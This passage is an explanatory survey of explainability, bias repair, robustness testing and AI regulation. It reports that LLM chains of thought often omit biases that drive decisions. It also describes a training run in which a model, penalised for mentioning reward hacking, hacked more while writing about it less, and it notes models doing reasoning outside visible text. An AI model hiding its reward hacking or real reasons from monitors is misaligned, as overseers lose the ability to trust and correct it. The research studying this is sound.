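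A few decisions will flip between the two versions by chance, so the test looks at whether more flip in one direction than in the other. If $a$ applications succeed only with the factor and $b$ succeed only without it, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(a-b)^2}{a+b}$$

Suppose 2,500 pairs produce 221 flips in favour of a factor and 129 against it. The difference of 92 is 3.7% of the pairs, and the test statistic is $92^2/350$, or about 24. If the factor had no effect, a result this extreme would occur about once in a million tests. The researchers also made the test stricter in proportion to the number of factors, because in a long list some will look important by chance.

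They then checked the reasoning behind the flipped decisions. They counted the factor as an unmentioned bias only if the reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of those decisions. Calling the factor irrelevant counted as citing it, but merely repeating a detail from the application did not.

Two versions of one loan application differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version and approved the other. It described the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in the first case and as outweighed by good credit in the second, and it never cited religion as a reason. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in its reasoning in only 12.4% of the decisions that flipped between versions.

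Other unmentioned effects were of similar size. In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women and five favoured applicants whose names or affiliations suggested that they were Black. Across all three tasks, every unmentioned effect of gender favoured women and every unmentioned effect of race favoured minorities. Arcuschin and colleagues also found biases that earlier studies of these tasks had not listed:

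- QwQ-32B preferred job applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job description did not ask for any language.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Gemma 3 approved more loans for applicants who seemed proficient in English.
- Both versions of Gemma 3 approved more loans when the application had a formal tone.

These are biases in the descriptive sense, and whether they are unfair depends on the decision. A preference for formal writing seems hard to justify in a loan decision, where it might also be a proxy for education or class.

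The written reasoning was still partly informative. Many factors that changed decisions, such as how close a job applicant lived, appeared in it. On the loan task, the check for cited factors removed about 97% of the candidate factors for QwQ-32B. Demographic details appeared most often in Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning, which mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But Grok sometimes mentioned a detail only to dismiss it, and the researchers would have counted that as a mention even if the detail had changed the decision.

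The method can also go wrong if a rewritten application changes more than the intended factor. The researchers discarded 42% of the suggested factors for this reason, but some flawed ones may have remained. The model used to judge whether the reasoning cited a factor matched human annotators' judgments 84% of the time. To test the whole procedure, the researchers secretly instructed a model to use particular biases. The procedure detected 85% of these and correctly excluded all the biases the model stated openly.

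The researchers found the unlisted biases by changing the applications and comparing the decisions. They would have missed most of these biases if they had only read the reasoning. The search was also limited to factors that a language model could generate, so any factor that neither people nor the model's output included would have gone undetected.

### Which influences get mentioned

A model's reasoning seems more likely to mention some kinds of influence than others. In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) used 100 questions about which of two objects was closer to the camera to test models that read both images and text. They added cues that pointed to the right answer in one version and to the wrong one in another. Some cues were in the text, such as a hint or asterisks around an option, and others were in the image, such as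 a thicker box around one object.

The best results came from models trained to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers. Their reasoning often included references to hints in the text, but less often to visual cues, and almost never to the thickness of a box or the position of an object. The other models' reasoning practically never included a reference to any cue, even when the cue changed many answers.

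The researchers then used the bird photographs and celebrity portraits from the earlier experiments on worst-group accuracy. For every model, a significant share of the chains of thought gave the background as a reason for calling a bird a waterbird or a landbird. None gave gender as a reason for the answer about hair colour, although the answers depended on gender and many of the chains of thought mentioned it. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models state an influence as a reason when it sounds reasonable, as a lake does for identifying a bird, but not when it sounds like a poor reason, as gender does for calling someone's hair blond.

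They did not test this idea directly, but it fits the loan example, since religion is not an acceptable reason to refuse a loan. It would also explain why training in reasoning helped models cite hints. Arcuschin and colleagues found no such benefit for QwQ-32B when they compared it with a related model. If the idea is right, written reasoning is least informative about the biases people most want to find.

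Sometimes a model reasoned correctly toward one answer and then abruptly switched to the answer that the cue suggested. Someone monitoring a model could look for such reversals without knowing the cue, but they were less common with visual cues. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic also tested whether reasoning models reveal that they used a hint, and found that they do not always do so (*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*).

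Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, looked for stereotypes in models' chains of thought. They gave five small open models questions that invite a stereotyped guess, such as who committed a crime when the text does not say. Another model judged whether each chain of thought was biased. The correlation between biased reasoning and biased answers stayed below 0.6 for every model and type of bias. If half of the answers and half of the chains of thought were biased, a correlation of 0.56 would mean the two matched in 78% of cases. Biased reasoning is a useful sign of a biased answer, but many biased answers come with reasoning that looks fair.

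The true link may be stronger, because Rajwal and colleagues counted every wrong answer as biased, including ordinary mistakes. They also found that the reasoning affects the answer. When they added a model's own unbiased reasoning to its prompt, its answers generally became less biased, and biased reasoning had the opposite effect.

### When training penalises the wording

Trying to improve a model by penalising it whenever its reasoning describes something undesirable can backfire, as a training run described in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) shows. The run concerned reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task properly. To estimate the effect of training on written reasoning, Google analysed this existing run, in which the grader could see the model's reasoning.

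*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes results showing that, during training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

If the model had begun with 100 hacks and the total had risen by the same 26%, unmentioned hacks would have increased from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen from 89 to 80. A monitor that searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have reported an improvement while the model's behaviour was getting worse.

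A model penalised in training for writing about its hacks can avoid the penalty by not hacking, but then it loses the reward from the hack. It can keep that reward and still avoid the penalty by hacking without writing about it. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept writing about its hacks at about the same rate, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model in the original run to stop mentioning them. The original run was small and not part of any released model, so its percentages may not carry over to other systems.

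The seven models that Arcuschin and colleagues tested all date from 2025, and some newer ones may be harder to monitor in this way. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro has an unusually strong ability to control what appears in its chain of thought. This removes one reason to trust its written reasoning, since a model with little control could not easily leave something out, but it does not show that the reasoning is misleading. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) repeats a press report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets a model do some of its reasoning outside the usual written sequence. The more reasoning a model does there, the less its text needs to contain.

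### How readers respond to explanations of wrong answers

An explanation may also affect how much people trust a wrong answer. In *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026), 205 participants each saw 40 questions with an answer and an explanation from a language model. Ten of the answers were correct, and the other 30 were wrong but had explanations designed to make them convincing. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and chose the main reason for their rating.

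Participants relied mainly on the explanation in about 65% of cases. Their average trust in those cases was 4.59 for correct answers and 4.53 for wrong ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. When they relied mainly on their own knowledge, the averages were 5.76 for correct answers and 4.47 for wrong ones. Trust in wrong answers was also about a point higher on hard questions, where participants were less able to check the answer, than on easy ones.

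Because every answer came with an explanation, this does not prove that explanations raise trust in wrong answers. The study by Adebayo and colleagues did include people who saw no explanation, and compared with them, unwarned participants who saw explanations were less willing to recommend the faulty network. Fan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Lakkaraju and colleagues, in which deliberately misleading explanations of an older type of model deceived experts. The effect probably depends on what the explanation contains, since people can become suspicious when a heat map highlights something odd but have no such cue when they read a fluent argument for a wrong answer.

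Fan and colleagues also made trust more likely by removing the least convincing explanations before their study began. An ordinary chatbot's mistakes may come with weaker arguments. Participants chose their own reasons for trusting an answer, so those who relied on the explanation may simply have been the ones who did not know the subject.

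## Why explaining a failure does not remove it

Even when an explanation is faithful and the reader recognises the fault, someone still has to repair the network. This means finding the cause, changing it without damaging the rest of the network, and showing that the same failure cannot arise in another way. An explanation mainly helps with finding the cause.

Ruling out other routes is harder because an explanation covers so little. It concerns one input or one mechanism inside the network, while robustness must hold for every permitted change to an input and fairness must hold for every group. A heat map of a CIFAR-10 picture explains one of the roughly $10^{3780}$ images that an attacker could choose within the usual limit on how much each pixel may change. Explaining a thousand more images hardly changes that proportion, and the attacker can pick one that nobody has explained.

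### Two models with nothing hidden

Both of the linear models worked through earlier fail even though anyone can read all their weights, so hidden workings cannot be the whole problem.

In the attack example, the model has 10,000 equally small weights, and an attacker who stays within the budget can move the score by at most 1.0. An input with a score of 1.5 is therefore provably safe, and an input with a score of 0.5 is not. Knowing this does not protect the second input. Removing any single weight would barely help, because each one contributes a ten-thousandth of the effect. Deleting half of the weights would halve the amount an attacker can move the score, but it would also roughly halve the scores of ordinary inputs, so about as many would remain vulnerable.

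A better repair would drop the inputs that an attacker can easily reverse, like the faint texture in the cats and dogs example, though the model would lose some accuracy on unaltered data. But identifying these inputs requires the data, because the weights do not contain that information.

In the bird example, the model gives the bird a weight of 1 and the background a weight of 1.8, and it is wrong whenever the two disagree. Setting the background's weight to zero repairs the model completely. However, no one can tell from the weights alone that the second is a fault, because that requires knowing that the background does not make a bird a waterbird.

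If the birds are hard to see, as in the noisy version of the example, removing the background would raise accuracy on the minority from almost zero to 84% but lower overall accuracy from about 95% to 84%. If the pictures contained another clue that usually accompanied the background, such as a photographer's name, the model could still use that.

The shortcut depends on one weight, while the vulnerability to attack is spread over 10,000. In real networks too, explanations have been much more useful for removing shortcuts than for stopping attacks.

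### Models that people can read from the start

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that high-stakes decisions should not rely on explanations of black boxes, which are models whose workings nobody can follow. Rudin warns that such explanations are likely to perpetuate bad practices and could do catastrophic harm, and recommends models that are interpretable by design, with possible uses in criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision.

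With a simple model, the explanation is the model itself, so it cannot misstate what caused an output. A reader who objects to the weight on the background can change that weight, and for a linear model an auditor can calculate the most that an adversarial change of a given size could shift the output. If a simple model predicts loan repayments about as well as a deep network, these are good reasons to choose it. But the simple model can still be fragile or biased, and a reader may see a weight on "postcode" without realising that postcode is a proxy for race.

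Interpretable models are harder to make for photographs, because a single pixel means very little. Some networks therefore compare parts of a picture with prototypes, which are stored patches from training pictures. The explanation might then be that a wing resembles a particular stored wing. *Birds look like cars* (2025) examines how an attacker could corrupt these explanations. Near the end of training, the program replaces each prototype with the training patch closest to it in the network's internal representation. An attacker with full access to the network can substitute other pictures at this stage, which makes the prototypes uninformative. Few attackers have such access, but the weakness is relevant to honest developers too, because a person can look at the two patches but the similarity between them is computed by a deep network.

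### Shifting race and gender to a midpoint

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) provides some of the strongest evidence that studying a network's internal workings can help repair it. Karvonen and Marks gave language models pairs of CVs that differed only in names and pronouns suggesting the candidate's race and gender, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt also contained one of four instructions against discrimination.

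With simple prompts, the four open models treated Black and White candidates almost equally. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page. The gap in interview rates for Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 percentage points. Across all models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black and female candidates. In the three commercial models, gaps of similar size remained after the researchers deleted the passages about diversity from Meta's text.

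The model's written reasoning did not reveal the cause. The researchers examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and the model never mentioned either in its reasoning. In one case, the model described experience in military computing as transferable for one candidate, but counted the same experience against a candidate with a different name.

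The researchers therefore edited the models' internal activity. Their method assumes that a network represents an attribute such as race as a direction in the activity of each layer:

1. They ran the model on a separate set of artificial decision prompts and calculated each layer's average activity for each of the two groups.
2. They subtracted one average from the other, divided each number in the result by its usual spread, and rescaled the whole list to length 1. This gave a direction $u$.
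3. They measured how far along $u$ each group's average lay, and took the midpoint $b$.
4. While the model read a real CV, they shifted its activity $v$ at every token and in every layer, so that its position along $u$ was always $b$.

For one attribute, the shift is

$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

Suppose the group averages lie at 3 and 1, so that $b = 2$. One candidate's activity lies at 2.8 and another's at 1.3, and both move to 2. The parts of the activity at right angles to $u$ stay the same. The researchers made this shift for race and gender together. They first tried moving the position to zero, but this damaged the Gemma 3 models so badly that the models stopped giving valid answers.

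The midpoint edit reduced the gaps to below 1 point in most tests and below 2.5 points in all of them. It also worked on anonymised CVs that mentioned an alumni group at a historically Black university, such as Howard, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. The researchers had found the race direction using other clues, so the models apparently represent race in a similar way when they infer it from a university. This suggests that one edit can block several proxies at once, which deleting a name or a column cannot do.

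The edit also had drawbacks. The table shows scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the share of candidates the model accepted with the realistic prompts.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
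| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The edit probably made Gemma 3 12B more lenient in general, which an employer would want to know. Karvonen and Marks say the changes in acceptance rates mainly reflect the correction of the bias, but that seems unlikely to explain all of this model's increase. If one group trails another of equal size by 12 points, raising it to the same level increases the overall rate by only 6 points, but the rate rose by 13.5.

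The method requires access to the network's internal activity, so the researchers could repair only the open models, although the companies that run the commercial models could repair those. Someone must also name the attribute and collect examples of each group. Karvonen and Marks covered only Black and White candidates and men and women, not age, disability or other races. They cite earlier work by Nguyen and Tan, who tried to edit race out of two smaller models but removed only about half the bias, and whose method worked poorly when the prompt's format changed.

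The new edit passed a wider range of tests, but that does not prove it works in other situations. The unedited models had also looked fair until somebody added a company description.

### Switching off features that a person judges irrelevant

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) describes a repair that does not require anyone to name the unwanted attribute first. The researchers trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using short biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly and the researchers had no exceptions to weight more heavily.

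They used sparse autoencoders to split the underlying language model's activity into features, and estimated how setting each feature to zero would change the classifier's output. They found 67 features with a substantial effect. For each one, they read the passages that activated it most and decided whether it was relevant to a person's profession. They switched off the 55 features they judged irrelevant, including some that promoted words associated with women.

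The table shows accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column shows how often the answers would have been right if the task had been to guess gender, where 50% is ideal.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features switched off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Retrained afterwards on the same skewed data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
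| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The retraining result is especially encouraging because the classifier could have learned to infer gender from the remaining features, which would still have helped it fit the skewed data. Instead, the figure for gender fell slightly, and the classifier did almost as well as one trained on balanced data.

The method needed the autoencoders, because when Marks and colleagues tried it with single neurons instead, they could interpret almost none of them. Even when they used the balanced data to choose which 55 neurons to switch off, worst-group accuracy rose only to 41.5%.

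There are several reasons for caution. The language model, Pythia-70M, has only 70 million parameters, and a person may not be able to review every relevant feature in a much larger one. The researchers who judged the features had designed the experiment, so they knew that gender was the unwanted signal, although the method does not require this. Gender is also easy to recognise in a biography. The autoencoders missed between 1% and 15% of the variation in the model's activity, and a shortcut in that part would have no readable feature to switch off.

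### Corrections with and without explanations

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared corrections that use explanations with two that do not, group DRO and retraining the last layer, on nine small, skewed image datasets. Eight of the datasets had 800 training images each, with only 8 in each group where the shortcut failed. The shortcuts included a watermark, a person's gender and the colour cast of tissue images from different hospitals.

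Three of the corrections use explanations:

- P-ClArC finds the direction in a layer that corresponds to the shortcut, much as a concept test does, and removes it from the network's activity.
- RR-ClArC trains the network further, with a penalty on its sensitivity to that direction.
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) generates realistic pictures with small changes that flip the network's answer, and a teacher checks each one. If making a watermark bolder changes the answer to "smiling" but the teacher sees that the person is still not smiling, the picture goes into the training set as "not smiling".

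The table averages the results over the nine datasets. Average group accuracy counts each group equally, however small it is.

| Correction | Uses explanations | Average group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Last layer retrained | no | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | no | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | yes | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | yes | 78.9% | 60.5% |
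| CFKD | yes | 84.1% | 63.4% |

A correction that used explanations had the highest average group accuracy on eight of the nine datasets, and the highest worst-group accuracy on seven.

The comparison somewhat favoured CFKD, which Bender helped invent. In place of a human teacher, CFKD used a network trained on balanced data, which gave it information the other methods lacked. Retraining the last layer normally uses fresh examples, but here it reused training pictures, most of which the network had already memorised. The study also tested only one network design and one shortcut per dataset. The study is good evidence that explanations can help when data is scarce, but weaker evidence about how much of CFKD's lead came from the explanations rather than the teacher.

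All the corrections except CFKD need labels showing which pictures contain the shortcut. Delzer and Bender tried to get these labels with SpRAy, a method that groups similar heat maps. It was reliable only for the simplest shortcut, the brightness of a plain background, and it failed completely for gender. In the portraits, it often grouped pictures by background colour instead, and in one set of tissue images it picked out a black bar that appeared in a few pictures. These may have been real shortcuts that nobody had planted, but the researchers had no labels to check this.

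CFKD also failed to improve one version of the tissue dataset, and the researchers could not tell why from the pictures it had generated.

CFKD searches for a small change to an image that flips the network's answer, which is also how attackers make adversarial examples. This search can produce meaningless noise, so CFKD uses an image generator and a smoothed copy of the network to get a visible change, such as a bolder watermark. These let it work around the original network's vulnerability to attack, which it has to do to repair the shortcut.

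### Why attacks have had no comparable repair

To repair adversarial vulnerability in a similar way, someone would need to know which internal features make attacks possible and be able to change them. Superposition is a plausible cause, but Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that nobody can yet control it in a real network.

Even estimates of a network's features are hard to check. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which sparse autoencoders whose feature directions had barely moved from random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several evaluations. A high score therefore does not prove that an autoencoder has found the features the network uses.

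It is not even clear that reducing superposition would always help. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimated how many features a layer effectively uses from the activity of a sparse autoencoder. If feature $i$ supplies a share $p_i$ of the total activity, the effective number is

$$F = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\right)$$

Four equally active features give $F = 4$. If one of them accounts for 97% of the activity and the others for 1% each, $F$ is about 1.2. The paper's measure of superposition is $F$ divided by the number of neurons.

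If superposition were the main cause of vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce this measure. It did when the task was hard or the network was small. But on easy tasks in networks with spare capacity, adversarial training increased the number of effective features and still made the networks more robust. This conflicts with the simplest version of the theory, but not necessarily with every version, because more features need not mean more harmful overlap. Gorton and Lewis also found that adversarially trained toy networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict. They suggest that the arrangement of the features matters too.

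There is stronger evidence that making a network robust makes it easier to explain. Bereska and colleagues cite studies in which adversarially trained networks learned features that were easier for people to interpret and closer to human perception. They also cite methods from interpretability research that improve robustness, such as penalising steep slopes in the loss during training. A gradient map displays almost the same slopes, but only the penalty changes the network's parameters.

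Gorton and Lewis suggest that robustness and interpretability may involve the same tradeoff. Superposition lets a network imitate a much larger one, so a network without it could represent fewer features, but it would be easier to interpret and harder to attack.

Attackers can also adapt to an edit. Karvonen and Marks could remove most of a bias by holding activations constant along one direction per attribute in each layer, because the CVs were not designed to get around the edit. But someone attacking an edited image classifier can recompute the gradient and use whatever directions remain.

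### Which failures explanation has helped repair

Explanation has helped most with biases that a person can recognise and that a network represents in a few features or directions. Gender in the biographies and race in the hiring decisions are both examples. In both cases, the researchers could also check the repair by comparing a few groups.

Explaining a model helps less when its training labels are biased, as loan officers' past decisions may be. An explanation could reveal that the model penalises applicants from one postcode, but removing the postcode from its inputs would not show which rejected applicants would have repaid, so the lender would still need better labels.

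Explaining a model has not produced a comparable repair for adversarial vulnerability. It also cannot guarantee that a planted backdoor is removed, because under standard cryptographic assumptions some backdoors cannot be detected by any efficient inspection.

Even when the repairs succeeded, the researchers learned that the bias was gone by testing the edited models on new cases, not from the explanation.

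## Tests, guarantees and legal duties as grounds for trust

If researchers confirm a repair by testing the repaired model, testing may be all that trust requires. Several writers on medicine argue roughly this. Their opponents reply that a good test record does not answer the complaint of someone the system has treated wrongly, and that the system may perform worse when conditions change.

### Whether reliability is enough

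In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They had good evidence that it did work, and London thinks the same kind of evidence can justify using an opaque algorithm. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. In the 1980s, doctors gave many heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because such beats often precede sudden death. A trial then found that two of the drugs raised the death rate.

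Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* that a doctor can justifiably believe an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning it gives correct results most of the time. Evidence of reliability can come from validation against real outcomes, tests under varied conditions and the algorithm's past successes and failures. They add that a justified belief about a patient does not settle what the doctor should do.

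In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current explanation methods cannot reassure a doctor about an individual decision. A doctor who sees part of a lung highlighted on a heat map may assume that the network responded to what a doctor would look for there. Ghassemi and her colleagues recommend thorough validation instead, though they accept that explanations can help developers find faults.

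People who hold this view can test for vulnerability to adversarial inputs by attacking the system and counting how often the attacks succeed, and for bias by comparing error rates between groups. Both tests are reasonable, but the comparison with drugs overstates how much trust they can justify in a neural network. Human bodies change slowly, and nobody is trying to make a drug fail. A hospital can change a network's inputs within a week by replacing its X-ray scanners, and an attacker looks for exactly the inputs that the tests missed.

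The best argument for giving reasons is that they help the person affected by a decision. A low error rate does not help an applicant whom a lender has wrongly refused, but knowing the reason lets them correct a wrong income figure or object to the use of their postcode. Reasons can also help us predict failures under conditions that nobody has tested. If we know that a network recognises wolves by the snow around them, we can expect errors on summer photographs without collecting any.

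Tests can detect unequal treatment that equal approval rates hide. In one test Ferrara proposes, a second classifier tries to predict each person's group from explanations of the model's decisions, in the form of Shapley values. If it does better than chance, the features contribute differently for different groups. That alone does not prove unfairness, since one group may have more debts. Another of Ferrara's methods therefore removes the part of the ranking that legitimate features can explain and tests whether the rest depends on the group.

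Explanations are a weaker defense against adversarial inputs. A reviewer might notice an absurd reason and overrule the system, but an attacker can manipulate some explanations too. An explanation also helps only if it gives the real reason. An applicant who is told that their debts were too high, when the model was responding to their religion, will contest the wrong reason.

Reliability is a better basis than explanation for deciding whether to use a system, because no explanation makes up for frequent mistakes. But knowing that a system is reliable does not show the people affected how to challenge a decision, so they may still need reasons for it.

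### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a network makes no mistakes on $n$ test cases, drawn independently from the cases it will meet in use. If its true failure rate were $p$, the chance of such a clean record would be $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

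If a model reads 3,000 test X-rays without a mistake, the upper bound on its error rate is about 0.1%. A hospital that processes 100,000 X-rays a year could still see about 100 mistakes. If only 60 of the test X-rays came from patients over 80, the bound for those patients is about 5%. To lower it to 0.1%, the hospital would have to test the model on 3,000 X-rays from patients over 80, again without a mistake.

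The bound also assumes that future cases resemble the test cases, so a clean test record in Boston gives no such bound for a hospital in California.

An attacker breaks this assumption. For example, a tester could try a million random patterns of permitted changes on an input with a score of 0.5 in the linear model with 10,000 equally small weights. Random changes mostly cancel out, so none would flip the answer, and the bound on the failure rate would be 3 in a million. An attacker who chooses the sign of each change still flips the answer every time.

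If an attack fails on 3,000 random pictures, the tester can conclude that it would succeed on fewer than about 0.1% of similar pictures. Another attack might still succeed on all of them, so the test does not give a bound on true robust accuracy. To get one, the tester would have to prove for each picture that no permitted change would fool the network.

### What other kinds of assurance add

Paired tests change only one attribute, such as the name on a CV, so they give direct evidence of whether that attribute affects decisions. They do not require access to the model's parameters. If no decision changes in 1,000 pairs, the change would flip fewer than about 0.3% of decisions on similar applications. However, Karvonen and Marks found that such a result may not hold once the prompt contains more realistic details. Some attributes, such as a patient's race in an X-ray, also cannot be changed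 without altering the rest of the input.

Reporting accuracy for the worst group also works for X-rays, if someone has recorded the groups. But when there are many small groups, the worst result is partly due to chance. Suppose a network has a true error rate of 10% in each of 20 groups, and a tester checks 50 people from each. The worst group will typically show about 9 errors, or 18%. A useful report therefore gives each group's size and the uncertainty in its error rate. It also lists the groups compared, because a network can be accurate for women overall and for older people overall but not for older women.

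Outside testers have less reason than a system's developer to stop once the first few attacks fail. If all their attacks fail, the value of that result depends on the time, methods and access they had, so their report should state all three.

A proof of robustness, such as the one for randomised smoothing, also covers attacks nobody has invented yet, as long as they change the input by no more than a stated amount. It does not show that the model's answers are correct or fair.

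Monitoring after release can catch changes in conditions that no earlier test included. By the 3/n rule, a fault that affects 1 case in 1,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 3,000 cases. Someone still has to recognise the fault, which a lender can rarely do for applicants it wrongly refused. Monitoring also detects a problem only after it has affected somebody.

Limits on what a system may do, such as a daily spending cap enforced by ordinary program code, work even when the model is wrong. Like output filters, they protect only against harms that someone anticipated. They are less useful against bias, since a system that may recommend job candidates but not hire them can still recommend them unfairly.

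### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places most of its requirements on "high-risk" systems. These include systems for hiring, education and law enforcement, listed in Annex III, and safety-related AI in products such as medical devices, covered through Annex I. In July 2026 the digital omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026, Official Journal of the European Union), amended the Act to postpone the main high-risk rules because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

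| Article | Main provision | Annex III uses, such as hiring | Annex I products, such as medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Data quality and checks for bias | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| 13 | Information for the organisation using the system | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| 86 | Explanation for the person affected | 2 August 2026 | not covered |

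As of December 2026, then, the requirements in Articles 10, 13 and 15 do not yet apply to anyone.

Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Developers must also look for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to prevent and correct them.

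Such checks often need information about race or health, which EU law protects as sensitive data. The omnibus moved the permission to use it from Article 10 to a new Article 4a, which already applies. Developers may use sensitive data if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. Deleting it could make later monitoring harder, because comparing the groups again would require new data. According to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) by the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a research organisation, the omnibus extends the permission to developers and users of all AI systems. It explicitly creates no duty to look for bias in systems that are not high-risk.

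Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the accuracy and robustness the developer measured and, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups. Article 13 therefore covers the reporting of test results as well as explanation.

The European Commission's text of *Article 15* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. It classes accidental errors and faults under robustness, and adversarial examples and poisoned training data under cybersecurity. Developers must include measures against these attacks "where appropriate". The article sets no minimum robust accuracy or perturbation budget, and leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks.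 *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions.

The omnibus also restates in the AI Act a rule from the EU's general law on the security of digital products. Under that rule, a high-risk system that meets the law's conditions is legally presumed to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. A buyer cannot learn from this presumption how often an attack on the model would succeed.

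*Article 86*, as published by the European Commission, lets a person ask for an explanation if an organisation used a high-risk system's output to make a decision that significantly affects them and that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers the uses in Annex III except critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply, and applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. An opinion article published by AlgoSoc argues that the similar right in data protection law may limit the practical effect of Article 86.

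Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it is doubtful whether anyone can rely on it yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply to Annex III uses until December 2027. Even then, under the amendments reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act will apply to high-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exempts older systems from Article 86 as well as from Articles 10, 13 and 15. A company could start selling a hiring system in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged without meeting any of these requirements. The exemption is narrower for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030.

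The omnibus gives the Commission's AI Office more power to check the systems it supervises, including those a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The office can order companies to provide access to a system and explain it, and can appoint independent experts and auditors. Outsiders could therefore test such a system even if its developer objected.

The Act treats explanation and robustness as separate duties. The omnibus's preamble lists bias, poor robustness, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency as distinct risks. An employer that clearly explains a rejection under Article 86 has not shown that its system meets Article 15, and it must still explain its decisions even if the system resists every known attack.

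### NIST's draft on attacks and mitigations

In the United States, NIST's work on attacks provides a shared vocabulary but imposes no legal duties. On 9 November 2026, Vassilev and colleagues published a draft successor to their 2025 *Adversarial Machine Learning*, with comments due by 18 December. It classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life when they occur, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In its announcement, NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on agentic systems, which are models that take actions such as browsing the web or sending email, and should inform later standards and practice guides.

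The draft's abstract describes methods for "mitigating and managing the consequences" of attacks. Consequences need managing only if some attacks succeed, so the draft does not present mitigation as a guarantee of prevention. Limiting what the model can do after a successful attack is therefore especially important for an agentic system. The draft covers attacks and defences, while NIST's risk management framework lists explainability and security as separate characteristics.
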